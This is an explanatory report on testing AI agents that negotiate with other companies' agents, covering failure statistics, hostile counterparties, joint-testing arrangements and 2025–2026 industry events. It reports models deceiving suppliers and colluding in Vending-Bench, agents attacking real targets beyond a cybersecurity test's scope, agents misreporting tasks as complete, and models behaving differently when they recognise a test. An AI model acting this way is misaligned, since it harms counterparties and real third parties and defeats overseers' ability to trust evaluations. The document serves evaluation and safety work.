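Opus earned $1,302 less than Grok when each worked alone but slightly more than Grok when they competed. Solo scores therefore don't reliably predict small differences in earnings when models share a market. They are also easy to confuse with Arena scores. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) presented Opus 5's average balance of $11,182 as a result from the July competition, although it came from the solo test.

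GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. If the three models had been equally good, one of them would still have won at least three games about a third of the time, so the wins alone prove little. GPT-6 Sol's large lead in the solo runs makes luck a less likely explanation.

Andon Labs found no collusion in this round, but all three models deceived their suppliers. Opus invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Gains from this conduct count toward the final balances, so a developer that used such a market to compare two versions of its agent by money alone might pick the one that cheated more successfully.

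Four games without collusion are weak evidence that these models don't collude. Models that colluded in half of all games would still go four games without colluding about 6 per cent of the time. The contrast with July is more informative, because Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena runs then. If the underlying rate of collusion were the same in both rounds, and six of the ten games involved collusion, all six would fall in the July round only once in 210 times. But all three models had changed between the rounds, so it's unclear which change mattered. Newer versions don't always behave better. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.8 as an improvement on earlier models and its successor Fable 5 as a step back towards them.

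Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, published in November 2025, simulates a market in which customers' agents search for businesses' agents, compare their proposals and pay them. The researchers reported that every model they tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which made replying quickly 10 to 30 times more advantageous to businesses than offering better quality. The purchasing agent's developer could check for this bias with little effort by repeating runs with the same quotes in a different order. If the agent has it, sellers will have a reason to compete on speed, and customers will get worse deals.

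### Counterparties that cheat

Ordinary counterparties may never exploit a weakness that a dishonest one would quickly find. Some test environments therefore include dishonest counterparties. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the newer version of the solo test added hostile suppliers and delayed deliveries. Futurism reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 struggled because it trusted suppliers too much. In one run it paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, and the supplier turned out to be out of business. It also bought cans of soda for $2.40 each.

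To challenge the purchasing agent, the tester could build a hostile seller that exploits an ambiguous term instead of lying outright. This seller might treat "please hold 50 units for us" as a binding order. Another might agree on a price and then slip a two-year service contract into the written terms.

The hostile agent should be able to adapt, because a real one would. Suppose each trick has an independent 5 per cent chance of working on the purchasing agent. A seller that tries 20 different tricks in each negotiation will succeed at least once in about 64 per cent of negotiations (1 − 0.95²⁰), but a tester who tries one fixed trick per run will report a success rate of about 5 per cent.

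The developer should report the average loss, the largest loss, and how many messages the seller needed to cause the largest loss. The average alone can hide a severe failure. If the agent loses nothing in 99 runs and $200,000 in one, the average is only $2,000. The developer should also include a comparison group of honest sellers who use similar language, since an agent could avoid every fraud by refusing to buy anything.

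### Counting unauthorised commitments

Suppose the purchasing agent's developer is most worried about unauthorised commitments, binding orders that the customer did not approve. Reid and colleagues mention several causes, including a withdrawn permission that doesn't reach the agent in time and a deal that the agents complete too quickly for a person to step in.

The developer counts a failure whenever a binding order falls outside the limits the customer had set at the time. It identifies failures by comparing the seller's order records with the customer's permission settings. The agent's summary isn't reliable enough, because an agent can report a task as complete when it isn't, as some did in *Agents of Chaos*.

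Three of the developer's five scenarios test the limits especially hard: the urgent order, the order with a budget below every seller's cost, and the order during which the customer halves the spending limit. With 100 runs of each, the developer has 300 runs per counterparty. It finds no failures when copies of its own agent act as the seller, and 12 when seller 7's agent does.

If a system has no failures in 300 runs, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its true failure rate is no higher than about 1 per cent, but not that it is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives approximately the same upper limit. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, the developer would need about 3,000 clean runs.

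The 300 runs against seller 7's agent produced 12 failures, a rate of 4 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2.3 to 6.9 per cent. The difference from the self-play result is very unlikely to be due to chance. If both counterparties caused failures at the same rate, all 12 would occur in the runs against seller 7's agent about once in 4,600 times.

If customers make 10,000 deals a day with seller 7, a rate of 4 per cent amounts to 400 unauthorised commitments a day. The interval around that rate gives a range of 230 to 690. Even the clean self-play result is compatible with up to 100 a day.

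These projections hold only if real deals resemble the test, but the developer chose its scenarios to cause trouble. If all 12 failures came from the scenario in which the customer halves the limit, the failure rate in that scenario is 12 per cent. If customers also change a limit in only 1 per cent of real negotiations, there will be 100 such cases a day and about 12 failures. The developer should therefore report each scenario separately, with its expected frequency. If it reports only the overall rate of 4 per cent, readers can't tell whether to expect 12 failures a day or 400.

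A developer that tests many sellers will also tend to overestimate the failure rate with the seller that looks worst. Suppose it runs 300 tests against each of ten sellers, and the true failure rate is 2 per cent with each. It should expect six failures per seller, but the unluckiest seller will typically show about ten, or 3.3 per cent. Before accusing that seller or redesigning its own agent, the developer should run fresh tests against that seller and estimate the rate from the new results alone.

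### Runs that share a market

The calculation for seller 7 treats the 300 runs as independent because the developer reset both agents, the stock and the prices each time. If the negotiations took place in a shared market, they would affect one another. An unauthorised order for 50 laptops could empty a seller's warehouse and force the next few buyers into urgent purchases. A seller's agent that keeps notes could learn that false deadlines work and use them on every later buyer. Failures would then come in clusters, and the developer would learn much less from ten failures in one cluster than from ten in independent runs.

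The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of runs in each market and *r* measures how alike the results within a market are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the developer runs ten markets with 30 negotiations each, and *r* is 0.1. The 300 negotiations are then worth about as much as

300 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.1) ≈ 77

independent ones. With the same 4 per cent failure rate, the confidence interval widens from 2.3–6.9 per cent to roughly 1.4–11 per cent. If all 300 took place in one market, no correction would help, because the developer would have no way to tell whether a second market would have gone the same way.

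The sample size is therefore the number of markets, not the number of companies. CEO Arena produced 216 company results, but they came from 27 markets and only three seeds. On a fixed budget, a developer usually learns more about a failure rate from many short markets than from a few long ones, though it still needs some long ones to catch effects that develop slowly.

Running the old and new versions of an agent with the same seeds makes the comparison fairer, because both face the same changes in demand. But the models' behavior still varies between runs. When Yan and colleagues repeated one seed, some models changed places in the rankings, and the average result for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max switched between profit and loss. Developers should repeat a seed several times before treating a difference as real.

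### What good tests can still miss

An agent may behave differently because it recognises a test. The models in the July Arena round knew that they were in a simulation, according to Inc. Russia. According to a talk summarised by the conference AI Engineer (2026), such a test may show how an agent would treat real customers, or only what it does when it believes that nobody can get hurt. An agent that suspects a safety test may behave better than it would in a real business, while one that thinks it is playing a game may lie more freely.

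Making the test more realistic reduces the risk that the agent will recognise it and behave differently, but can't eliminate that risk. The developer can also compare runs in which the agent mentions a test or simulation with runs in which it doesn't. If unauthorised commitments occur in 1 per cent of the runs in which the agent mentions a test and 6 per cent of the others, the overall rate probably understates the rate in real use. The comparison isn't conclusive, because an agent can recognise a test without mentioning it.

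A test can also miss some of a counterparty's behaviour, whether or not anyone meant to hide it. If seller 7's agent applies an unusual cancellation rule in one negotiation out of 500, there is about a 55 per cent chance that 300 runs will never trigger it. More runs will help if the rule applies at random, but not if it applies only to orders above $50,000 and the test never places one. The seller may also update its agent during the test, so the developer should repeat a few identical runs at the start and end to check whether the responses have changed.

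Some effects take longer to appear than the test lasts. In CEO Arena, development projects typically took 45 to 150 simulated days, so a 30-day run would usually have recorded their cost but missed their benefit. The Alan Turing Institute's *Multi-Agent System Testing* warns that agents may develop patterns of interaction after deployment that did not appear in the first tests. The developer should therefore look at trends as well as final results. A price that rises by 0.1 per cent a day is only 3 per cent higher after a month, which looks like noise, but 65 per cent higher after 500 days.

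A test that finds a failure may not show whose fault it was. Suppose all 12 unauthorised commitments happened because the purchasing agent failed to check the new spending limit and seller 7's agent treated a request to hold stock as an order. Both errors were necessary, so fixing either agent would prevent all 12. By that measure, each agent is responsible for 100 per cent of the failures, and the shares add up to 200 per cent.

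The developer can still find out which changes work by trying them one at a time and repeating the same scenarios. It might have its agent check the limit again immediately before committing. In another set of runs, both agents could exchange a structured statement of the terms before the order becomes binding, as Reid and colleagues recommend. If checking the limit again alone reduces the failures to zero in 300 runs, the developer has a repair it can make without seller 7's help, whereas exchanging terms would need seller 7's cooperation. The result doesn't settle who should have acted first.

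Each of these weaknesses affects some methods more than others, which is a reason to use several. Reid and colleagues (2025) recommend combining simulations, comparisons with a baseline, attacks by testers and data from real use. They also recommend increasing the agents' exposure to possible harm in stages. If a simulated market and a few supervised real purchases both produce unauthorised commitments, a peculiarity of the simulation is unlikely to be the cause.

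### Keeping the test away from live systems

If the purchasing agent had been connected to real marketplaces during the test against seller 7, each of its 12 failures would have been a real order. Sellers might have shipped the goods, and other customers might have found them out of stock. A test of whether an agent exceeds its authority needs barriers that still work when it does, so telling the agent to stay inside the test isn't enough.

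In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that agents under evaluation had taken harmful actions against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 actions aimed at real targets during cybersecurity tests. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, switched off some of their safeguards, and not told them to avoid the internet. The article also describes another organisation's test, in which a model had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website that shared its name with a fictional company in the exercise.

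These were cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, so they don't show how often a shopping agent would do anything similar. But the mistakes in setting them up could happen in any test. A source told Axios that the companies involved had not fully agreed on the procedures and safeguards, and that they had different expectations of how the tests with internet access would run. A cross-developer test involves at least two companies' systems, which makes such misunderstandings more likely.

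The institute's researchers weren't sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. The same uncertainty makes simulated markets hard to interpret, but the consequences here are worse, because an agent that mistakes the real world for a simulation may harm somebody, while the opposite mistake spoils a result.

When testing the purchasing agent, the developer should block all network connections by default and open only those the test needs. Invented companies should have names and web addresses that belong to nobody, and the payment details should be unable to move money. Somebody should watch the runs live and be able to stop them immediately. The AI Security Institute is adding similar controls on when agents can reach the internet, along with monitoring intended to block malicious activity before it reaches outside systems.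 When two companies test together, they should write down who is responsible for each barrier and who to call if one fails.

Isolation makes a test less realistic, and some testers use live systems on purpose. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs start real businesses and compete for profit. Results so far are modest, and one business on the benchmark's page had made four sales and lost $177. Tests like this can show how real customers respond, which a simulation may not reproduce. To test a purchasing agent this realistically, a developer could let it buy a few items from sellers who have agreed to take part, with a small spending cap and a person approving each order. The developer should run the isolated tests first, because any mistake in a live test will also affect the sellers.

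## Testing jointly with competitors

The purchasing agent's developer can learn a lot from rented models and stand-ins, but to test its agent against the sellers' finished products before release, it needs the makers of those products to take part. Older industries have faced the same problem, because their products also interact in use and their companies also want to keep designs secret. Medicine, share trading, electronics and aviation each solved it differently.

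### Standard partners for new drugs

A patient may take a new drug alongside any of thousands of others, so its maker can't test every pair. In 2024 regulators and drug companies agreed on a shortcut called ICH M12, a guideline that focuses on the enzymes and other proteins the body uses to process drugs. One group of enzymes, CYP3A, breaks down more medicines than any other.

To find out whether other drugs affect the new drug, researchers give it to volunteers with itraconazole, an antifungal that strongly blocks the enzyme CYP3A. If itraconazole hardly changes the level of the new drug, the maker can usually skip tests with weaker CYP3A blockers. To find out whether the new drug affects other drugs, researchers give it with midazolam, a sedative that the body removes mainly through CYP3A. If the new drug raises the volunteers' total exposure to midazolam at least fivefold, the guideline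 classes it as a strong CYP3A inhibitor.

AI developers could do something similar with a few reference agents. One reference seller would press the purchasing agent hard, for instance with false deadlines, to test whether others can harm it. Another would give in unusually easily, to test whether the purchasing agent harms others. A developer is more likely to forget the second test, because its own customers profit when their agent harms a seller. Developers could run both tests without a competitor's agreement, just as a drug company can buy midazolam without a rival's.

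The comparison fails because pharmacologists know the main enzymes, and midazolam is always the same molecule. Nobody has a complete list of the ways one agent can affect another, and a reference agent built on a 2025 model may poorly predict how the sellers of 2027 will behave. The drug studies are also incomplete, because ICH M12 covers drugs that change each other's levels in the body but not drugs whose effects add up. The sleeping pill and painkiller in the earlier example could pass these studies and still stop a patient's breathing.

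### A test market supplied by the exchange

Technical standards under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, require exchanges to give their members a test environment, so that trading firms don't find out on a live market that a new algorithm can start a crash. The environment must be separate from the real market and imitate it as realistically as possible, including disorderly conditions. Before deploying or substantially changing an algorithm, a firm must certify that it has tested the algorithm to avoid contributing to disorder, and explain how. It can run the tests in the exchange's environment or elsewhere.

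Under this system, competitors don't have to make agreements with each other or reveal their algorithms. Each deals only with the exchange, which they all use anyway. An online marketplace could provide the same service for agents that buy and sell.

But many agents don't trade through an exchange. The purchasing agent may negotiate with one seller by email and with the next through a website. Orders on an exchange also have fixed meanings, whereas "please hold 50 units for us" can be a request or a purchase. Even in finance, a simulator that replays past orders can't show how rivals would have reacted to the new algorithm, so a simulated market for AI agents would need counterparties that react.

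### Limits that replace pairwise tests

A thousand electronic products form 499,500 pairs, and any pair might be used side by side. Manufacturers avoid testing the pairs by testing each product twice, once to measure how much electromagnetic disturbance it emits and once to check that it still works when exposed to disturbance. That takes 2,000 tests. Under typical standards, a household device may emit a field of about 100 microvolts per metre, measured three metres away, but must tolerate 3 volts per metre, which is 30,000 times as much. The gap is so wide partly because the emission limits also protect radio reception, and partly because devices have to withstand phones and other transmitters.

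A limit of this kind would have stopped the booksellers' spiral. If a marketplace forbade every pricing program to charge more than the highest price a rival was already charging, the highest price in the market could never rise, however many sellers there were. No seller would need to know another's pricing rule. Testing each program alone would show that profnath's complied and bordeebook's did not.

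However, the limit would ban bordeebook's reasonable plan of charging extra for a book it first had to buy. It would also not prevent collusion, because sellers that all match each other's high prices are within the limit. Regulators can set limits for electronics because they can measure a field in volts per metre and predict what it does to a circuit. No such scale exists for the influence of a message, and one polite sentence may affect an agent more than a page of threats. Limits are therefore most useful where agents exchange quantities, such as prices, orders and spending.

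### Aircraft that agree on a direction

Airliners carry equipment that alerts pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Several manufacturers make this equipment, and if the units on both aircraft recommended a climb, they could cause a collision. The units therefore exchange messages over a common protocol to select opposite directions. If both simultaneously select the same direction, the unit on the aircraft with the higher identification number reverses its selection.

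Engineers can't test collision-avoidance equipment by flying airliners at each other thousands of times, so they simulate encounters. For the newest generation of the equipment, researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used radar recordings to build statistical models of how aircraft meet, then ran millions of simulated encounters. This let them compare the risk of a near collision with and without the equipment, including when the other aircraft didn't carry it. AI developers could similarly use records of real negotiations to simulate each kind of encounter about as often as it occurs in practice.

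A protocol can fail to protect people when one party doesn't follow it. In 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. The planes' collision-avoidance equipment instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend, but the Russian crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend.

Aviation had an easier problem, because nobody on either aircraft wants a collision. A buyer and a seller want different prices, so either may gain by sending a misleading message. The aviation standards also specify much of the decision logic itself, so different manufacturers' units behave alike. AI companies compete on how their agents decide, so they are unlikely to agree to use the same logic. They could still agree on a protocol for steps where both sides want the same thing, such as confirming whether an order is binding.

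### Five arrangements for AI developers

The table shows how AI developers could test together. They could combine several of these arrangements, for example by having a neutral host use protected computing.

| Arrangement | Who sees what | Who pays | Check on the version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral exchange | Each developer sees the other system's replies | Each developer, for its own tests | Comparison with the product on public sale |
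| Neutral host | The host sees everything that passes between the systems | Members, through fees | A digital fingerprint of the software |
| Government institute | Officials may see unreleased models; the public sees a summary | Mostly taxpayers | Later tests of the released version |
| Marketplace | The marketplace sees conduct on its own platform | Participants, through fees or commission | Monitoring after entry |
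| Protected computing | Nobody sees another party's model; all see the agreed results | Participants | A fingerprint signed by the hardware |

A bilateral exchange is the quickest to start because it needs only two companies, but it becomes unwieldy as more join. Ten developers who all want to test against one another would need 45 agreements, but only ten if each signed with a host instead. A host can also keep each company's detailed results from the others. Andon Labs already does part of this job with its vending-machine market, but a host for cross-developer testing would need the finished agents.

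If each developer chooses and pays its own host, the host is less independent because it may lose customers by reporting unfavorable results. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid for ratings of the securities they were selling. A common fund that assigns hosts to developers would reduce the conflict, though someone would have to run it.

Governments already have institutes with access to several developers' models. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes how the American and British AI safety institutes tested o1 before OpenAI released it in December 2024. During a limited period of access, the institutes ran separate but complementary tests of its hacking, biology and programming abilities, and they gave OpenAI their findings before the launch. They also tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only for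 comparison. On 40 public hacking challenges, for example, o1 solved 45 per cent and the best comparison model solved 35 per cent. The institutes had access to both companies' models and a shared set of tasks, but these tests did not have the models interact. Testing interactions would mainly have required a different test design, rather than new access.

A marketplace operator has the most leverage because it can refuse entry to any agent whose developer won't test. It also sees what the agent does afterwards. But its interests may differ from its customers'. An operator that earns 10 per cent of every sale collects more from a $900 laptop than from an $800 one, as long as not too many buyers leave. It will want to catch agents that fail to deliver, but it has less reason to look for agents that keep prices high.

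### Testing models that nobody can see

Protected computing could help when developers trust neither each other nor a host. Its most practical form uses processors that keep a program and its data encrypted in memory, so even the computer's owner can't read them. The processor also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it has loaded, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.

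A test of the purchasing agent might go as follows:

1. The purchasing agent's developer and seller 7's developer agree on a test program, and both inspect it.
2. Each encrypts its own system and sends it to the protected computer.
3. The computer sends back a signed fingerprint of the test program it is running.
4. If the fingerprint matches the program they inspected, each developer releases the key to its system.
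5. The two agents negotiate, and the program releases only the agreed results, such as the number of unauthorised orders.

Each developer learns how often the combination failed, but doesn't get the other's model or instructions. A developer that learns of 12 failures without seeing the negotiations won't know what to change. The parties could agree to release only the transcripts of failed runs, with trade secrets removed.

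Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected processors, sometimes by attaching equipment to the machine, so a careful developer would also want to know who has physical access to it. Secure multi-party computation uses cryptography instead of special hardware to let several computers calculate a result without any of them seeing all the inputs, but it is currently far too slow for thousands of negotiations between large models. Protected computing also doesn't help test agents that depend on live websites or outside databases, unless the developers copy those into the test.

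### Entering a specially behaved version

A developer might submit a version that behaves better in the test than the one it sells. Carmakers have done this. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust from cars in ordinary traffic.

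AI companies have also submitted versions that differ from the models they release. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public ranking in which people compare two models' answers. It came second. The released model ranked much lower when LMArena added it. Meta had labelled its entry "experimental", but many readers of the ranking took it for the released product.

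A fingerprint can prove that a developer later releases the same software that was tested, if somebody can check both. It needs to cover the whole product, including the model's instructions and filters. In guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI asks evaluators who test safeguards to report which configuration they tested, the software around the model, and how much effort they put into the attack. A joint test should record the same details for every participant.

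The Volkswagen case suggests a second check: buying the product anonymously and comparing it with the submitted version. Suppose seller 7's submitted agent reaches deadlock in 4 of 200 negotiations, while the version on sale does so in 16 of 200. If the two versions were the same, a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 100 comparisons. An innocent update might explain the difference, so the host could ask seller 7's developer about it.

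A model that recognises tests on its own could pass both checks. Its fingerprint would match, and an anonymous buyer might notice the difference only if the buyer's orders looked like real business.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI ran the best-known joint exercise between AI competitors in the summer of 2025. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which they considered representative of OpenAI's most widely used models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company chose its own tests and ran them through the other's API, with some filters relaxed. The companies showed each other their results before publishing, to avoid serious misunderstandings.

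Anthropic's largest test used a version of Claude as an automated investigator. Starting from 250 written prompts, it played users and invented situations for the model under test. For each model, the main scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. A second copy of Claude graded the conversations without being told which model it was grading. OpenAI used its own existing tests, including one in which users tried to trick a model into revealing a password.

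| Tester | What the test examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with harmful requests | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often complied; o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious |
| Anthropic | Excessive agreement with users | A problem to some degree in every model except o3 |
| Anthropic | Blackmail in invented scenarios | 9 per cent of runs for o3 and 1 per cent for o4-mini, in a modified setting |
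| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | Perfect scores for both Claude models and o3 |
| OpenAI | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| OpenAI | Factual questions | The Claude models refused up to 70 per cent; o3 and o4-mini refused fewer but made more errors |
| OpenAI | Scheming | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall |

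Bowman and colleagues found no model from either company to be severely misaligned, but saw worrying behaviour from all of them in simulated settings.

The two companies' results don't support a ranking. Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios around known weaknesses of Claude, and OpenAI had taken one set of prompts from attacks that it described as developed against its own models. Both choices may have favoured the other company's models. But Anthropic's main test software put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage because it gave models their tools through plain text, a format designed for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6 per cent of all transcripts, which Bowman and colleagues attribute almost entirely to the format. In a joint test of finished agents, similar errors caused by the test setup could look like a failure to cooperate.

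The exercise produced thousands of conversations between Claude and GPT, but it did not test how a Claude product and an OpenAI product would behave when working on the same task. Claude acted as an investigator, under instructions to provoke bad behaviour, and the graders scored only what the other model did. The exercise could therefore have shown that GPT-4.1 gives dishonest financial advice, but not that a Claude agent managing a pension would accept it.

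The two companies drew slightly different conclusions. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run and said that additional standard software would make future rounds easier. Bowman and colleagues emphasise the logistical work and the need for experience with unfamiliar models. They expect closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, and think that publishing test materials for anyone to use may scale better. Publishing materials works well for testing single models but helps less with testing interactions between agents, because a developer that downloads a rival's materials still doesn't have the rival's agent.

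### An agreement that may have collapsed

In September 2026 several outlets, drawing on The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, reported that the two companies had been working on another exchange. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that the deal would have been legally binding. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models to look for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour, and neither would have kept the other's data.

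Rai described the negotiations as continuing, as did Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) said the companies had dropped the deal after it reached the contract stage. Ehsan, writing for an investment site, may have had no better information than the others, but neither company appears to have announced a signed agreement since.

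Even if they had signed, the reported terms would have covered only another round of testing each other's models. The terms could still serve as a template, since a written contract would remove the doubt about whether testing breaks a provider's terms of service. The ban on keeping data would hamper interaction tests, because a developer needs transcripts to find out why two agents failed and to check a repair later. A better clause might let both sides keep transcripts of failed runs for a fixed period but forbid training on them.

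### Shared environments and the proposals of 2026

Reid and colleagues prefer shared test environments and do not propose a law that makes joint testing mandatory. Their federated setting would not need one, because participants can impose the obligation on themselves. This could work on a marketplace that can exclude participants who refuse, but it would not cover agents that meet on the open internet.

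The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* is a memo based on a workshop it held with the Brookings Institution in Paris in 2026. The memo calls for evaluations and sandboxes (closed test environments) that show how agents behave with other systems, including whether they collude, come into conflict or give in to hostile influence. It also calls for agent IDs, continuous monitoring, incident reports, and incentives such as insurance and purchasing standards.

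The IDs matter for joint testing because a test result is useful only to someone who can tell which agent it applies to. If seller 7's agent carried a verifiable version number, then before placing a large order the purchasing agent could check whether anybody had tested that version. Deciding who should build and pay for the sandboxes is harder. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026) describes a September 2026 seminar at which the foundation took up the division of responsibilities. The seminar followed the original workshop, which about 40 experts attended.

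OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning a standards body that could one day run such tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the plan on 15 September. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the body would take that name and be modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* adds that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. FINRA, by contrast, is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission.

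Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the six signatories of the White House Accord of 29 September promised to meet regularly on safety standards. They also promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the reports. The accord is voluntary and sets no detailed standards for what evaluators must test, so the signatories could include joint tests of interacting agents but don't have to.

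The "Paris call for AI safety and security" is similarly open. Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, agreed to allow some independent testing of their models, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta did not sign. The purchasing agent will probably meet sellers that run on Google's models, so a joint test with only the signatories would miss some of the agent's main counterparties.

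### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with much the same access as employees. Anthropic acted first. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic can remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design.

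Other evaluators have less freedom. Those with the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, including the biosafety organisation SecureBio, need its permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the assessment, the four firms can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR will study alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest training run of a particular kind, and Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions.

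These evaluators assess one company at a time, so their work isn't cross-developer testing. But METR now has people with deep access to both Anthropic and OpenAI, access that no competitor is likely to get. It could tell both companies which interactions look risky, or confirm that the version each company entered in a joint test was the one it was about to sell. The companies would have to change their agreements to allow this, because METR would otherwise have to keep what it learned at each company secret from the other.

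Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model is not enough, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo sells evaluations and wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The paper's point about timing also applies to interactions between developers' systems. If a joint test two days before launch shows that the purchasing agent and seller 7's agent misread each other's orders, both companies will be tempted to release anyway.

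### How joint tests could help competitors collude

Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other, but a joint test could harm customers even if no company shares a secret, because of how the companies define success. Companies that test pricing agents together would want to avoid large price swings, and might count a market as healthy if its prices settle.

In Lee's simulated markets, Gemini and Claude together reached stable prices and near-monopoly profits, while Claude and GPT had unstable prices but roughly competitive profits. A test that rewarded stability would have approved the first combination and required changes to the second. Those changes might have taught the agents to stop competing.

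The designers of a joint test should include someone who represents buyers, and the results should include the prices customers pay. A neutral host is better placed to insist on this than two sellers who test privately.

Regular contact between rivals also attracts suspicion. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* mentions a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. The case is about the pace of development, not joint testing, but developers that test together would be wise to publish their rules and who takes part.

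### Keeping the test open to newcomers

Established developers could keep others out through a joint test, perhaps without intending to. Suppose ten developers share a host that costs $5 million a year. If they split the cost equally, each pays $500,000, which is trivial for a company with $1 billion in sales but a quarter of the sales of one with $2 million. If they instead pay in proportion to sales, and the other nine have sales of $1 billion each, the small company pays about $1,100.

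Newcomers face another barrier besides fees. A newcomer that must test against every established agent depends on its competitors to supply them, and a competitor that is slow to respond can delay a launch by months. A fair rule would require any developer with an agent already in the market to keep a test version available to the host. If it didn't, newcomers could enter without testing against that agent, so the established company would bear the risk of its own delay.

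The pass mark can also favour incumbents. If their agents all send offers in one format, a newcomer that uses a clearer format may cause misunderstandings in the test and appear to be at fault. Hosts should record such a failure against the combination of agents, and rerun the test changing one side at a time before asking either developer to adapt.

### False assurance

The label "jointly tested" sounds more convincing than it should. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, doubts that we can learn much from a test beyond its specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that researchers can't yet evaluate even the simplest AI well, and that each step from a model to a system to several agents adds more sources of variation.

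Sharing one test can make this worse, because every developer has the same blind spot. Suppose a test finds a certain fault half the time. If three developers run independent tests, the chance that all of them miss it is 1 in 8, compared with 1 in 2 if they share one test. The shared test is cheaper, but Bowman and colleagues remark that no single team can explore all the useful ideas for evaluations. A group that pays for one environment can keep some of that variety if each member writes its own scenarios and holds a few of them secret until the day of the test.

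A developer may also learn late that a test involving its model has gone wrong. OpenAI says the UK's AI Security Institute told it on 3 August 2026 that models from OpenAI and another developer had gone beyond the scope of a cybersecurity evaluation that had begun nine days earlier. The company has since promised to bring institutes, evaluators and other developers together to agree on safer practices, including clearer ways to report incidents.

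Customers will rarely read the full report of a joint test, so its summary has to be hard to misunderstand. "Ten leading agents tested together" could mean that the host tested all 45 pairs, or that it put the ten agents into one simulated market and ran it once. A customer deciding whether a purchasing agent is safe to use with a particular selling agent needs to know whether the host tested those two together, which versions it used, and how many times it ran the test.

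## Deciding on release and testing again afterwards

The purchasing agent's developer now has to decide whether to release an agent that made unauthorised orders in 4 per cent of its test runs with seller 7. If all 12 failures came from the 100 runs in which the customer halved the spending limit, the developer should expect about 12 unauthorised orders a day, not 400.

### Setting a limit before seeing the result

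A developer should decide before the test what failure rate it would accept, because afterwards the launch date will influence its judgement. Suppose this developer had decided to accept at most five unauthorised orders a day with seller 7. Twelve failures in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate of 7 to 20 per cent, or 7 to 20 unauthorised orders a day with 100 changed limits. Even seven is more than the developer would accept, so it shouldn't release the agent as it is. If the range had been three to nine orders, the developer would have needed more runs before deciding.

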